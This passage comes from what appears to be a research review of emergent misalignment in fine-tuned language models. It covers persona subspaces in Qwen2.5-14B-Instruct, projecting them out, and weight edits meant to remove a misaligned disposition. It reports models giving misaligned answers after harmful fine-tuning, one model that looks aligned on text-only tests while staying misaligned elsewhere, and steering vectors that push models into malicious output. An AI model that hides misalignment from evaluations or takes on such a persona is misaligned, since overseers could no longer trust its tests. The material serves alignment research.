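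Keeping the worst of three answers makes the remaining problem look more frequent than it is. If one answer in six scored 100 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 17, but the average worst-of-three score would be $100 \times (1 - (5/6)^3) = 42$. The results are therefore not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 0.5%. Gulati and Raval tested only one model and one round of repair, and did not try correct answers about faces, which might have worked better.

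The results also depend on whether the questions include images. The misaligned model scored 70.71 for misalignment on questions with images but 41.19 on text alone. With a smaller fine-tuning update, the scores were 39.12 and 1.19. In a text-only test, that second model would have appeared aligned, as a GPT-4o model did on the standard questions even though it still gave misaligned answers with the coding prompt.

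### A persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct

Nadaf tested the role of a persona more directly by blocking it during harmful fine-tuning and later trying to remove it from the weights. Nadaf derived the persona from the ordinary chat model, before any harmful training. The model wrote a reply, and Nadaf then ran the model over that reply twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Since the reply was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker.

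Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four fields, including medicine and code, and summarised the differences in each field with four directions. On average, these sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style.

Together, such directions form a persona subspace. To block it, Nadaf removed the part of every activation that lay inside it:

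$$x \leftarrow x - UU^{\top}x$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. In the toy example, where $U$'s only column is $(1, 0)$, this turns $(4, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$.

Harmful fine-tuning led to 27.7% misaligned answers without the block and none in any of the 83 groups of test prompts with it. Blocking a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona to the untouched chat model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect.

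But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, with the score for that behaviour falling from 0.902 to 0.000. The model may need the persona to give reckless advice in any field, or the block may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The two scores are also not independent, because both come from the same judge's ratings of how aligned the answers are.

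Blocking the persona had less effect after training. In a model that was already misaligned, it removed only 36% of the misalignment, with a wide margin of error. The misaligned model may produce bad answers in ways that don't depend on the persona, or the block may work less well once the model is misaligned.

Nadaf then tried three ways of editing the misaligned models' weights. To evaluate the edits, Nadaf compared the probabilities of fixed replies instead of judging new ones:

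$$M = \text{mean} \log p(\text{misaligned reply}) - \text{mean} \log p(\text{aligned reply})$$

The first edit was meant to remove a general tendency towards misalignment but keep the model's ability to portray a bad author. The ability fell at least as much as the tendency, though the test was too small to rule out a useful difference. Harmful fine-tuning had changed the model's weights, and the second edit subtracted the persona's part of that change. This did not reduce misalignment, probably because the persona's part was only 0.3% of the change.

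The third edit removed the persona subspace from weights that write to the residual stream. Nadaf then added the persona back in increasing doses and found that misalignment began at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to remove.

The dose test is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding a direction bypasses the weights that would normally produce it. An edit that stopped the model from ever producing the persona itself might leave its response to the added direction unchanged. The second extraction is stronger evidence because it uses activations that the edited model produced itself.

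All three edits left the disposition in place, but other weight edits might still remove it. All three changed the weights along directions that overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as expected by chance. Harmful fine-tuning had concentrated its changes in another set of directions, which Nadaf never edited after training.

Nadaf did restrict changes along that other set during harmful fine-tuning. This lowered $M$ by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random restriction. But it also weakened the model's legitimate ability to play a bad character on request. A similar score for that ability fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random restriction barely changed it.

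The study is by one author and uses one model and one fine-tuning method. As Nadaf acknowledges, the persona comes from a chat model, so it existed before the harmful fine-tuning but not necessarily before post-training. Its directions overlap with the Assistant Axis, which could mean that post-training helped to form them, but blocking only the part outside that axis still prevented all misalignment. Nadaf also reports that Drake and Eberstadt blocked a persona direction in two other sizes of model and found less misalignment in both, which provides some outside support.

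The best hint that a concept can move comes from work by Chen and colleagues, which Nadaf cites. They penalised a trait's direction while training the trait into a model, and the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. A test that used only the old direction would have missed it. Repairs that use good examples put no particular pressure on any direction, so they may not move concepts in this way.

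### What follows if the concept is still there

To test whether a concept survives a mitigation, researchers can take a feature or steering vector made beforehand, ideally from the base model, and apply it to the mitigated model. If the feature still activates on the same content and the vector still produces the same behaviour, the concept is still there and its direction has not completely rotated. Some people would go further and conclude that the model is still misaligned despite the mitigation.

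That last step is weak, because a usable direction shows only that a model can represent malice and produce malicious text when someone adds the direction. A malicious goal would have to affect the model's behaviour without steering. Wang and colleagues could steer even the ordinary GPT-4o into misalignment, and Nadaf's original chat model gave more misaligned answers under the strongest steering than the fine-tuned model gave without steering. If steerability proved hidden misalignment, both of these ordinary chat models would be misaligned too.

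Researchers should therefore compare a repaired model with one that never needed repair. In the toy example, answers turn malicious when the reading exceeds 3. Suppose an ordinary question gives a reading of 0 in the untouched model and 1 in the repaired one. A push of 2.5 raises these readings to 2.5 and 3.5, so only the repaired model gives a malicious answer. Both models contain the concept, but the repaired one needs a smaller push to produce malicious answers.

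GPT-4o may have kept a leftover misaligned tendency after training on health advice, since its toxic persona feature was still more active than normal. The coding-prompt experiment gives behavioural evidence of such a tendency, because only the repaired model gave misaligned answers. Those answers were few, but they are better evidence of a leftover tendency than successful steering is.

A safe model also needs concepts of harm. It has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them, and it may have to moderate abusive comments or summarise a crime novel. Wang and colleagues found that a randomly chosen role-play jailbreak activated the toxic persona feature more strongly than a randomly chosen harmless request 96% of the time. Erasing the feature could therefore remove useful information about a request, although this result doesn't prove that the model uses the feature to refuse.

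A mitigation can succeed even if a misaligned concept persists in the model. The concept could stay active when the model reads about cruelty but no longer shape the assistant's own advice. Averaging the activity of the concept's feature over a whole conversation would not separate these uses, so researchers would have to measure it separately on the user's text and the model's replies.

A misaligned concept that remains in the model after a mitigation is a security risk when other people can change the model, even if the model has no malicious goal. Anyone with the weights can add a direction to the activations or fine-tune the model again, as the GPT-2 experiment illustrates.
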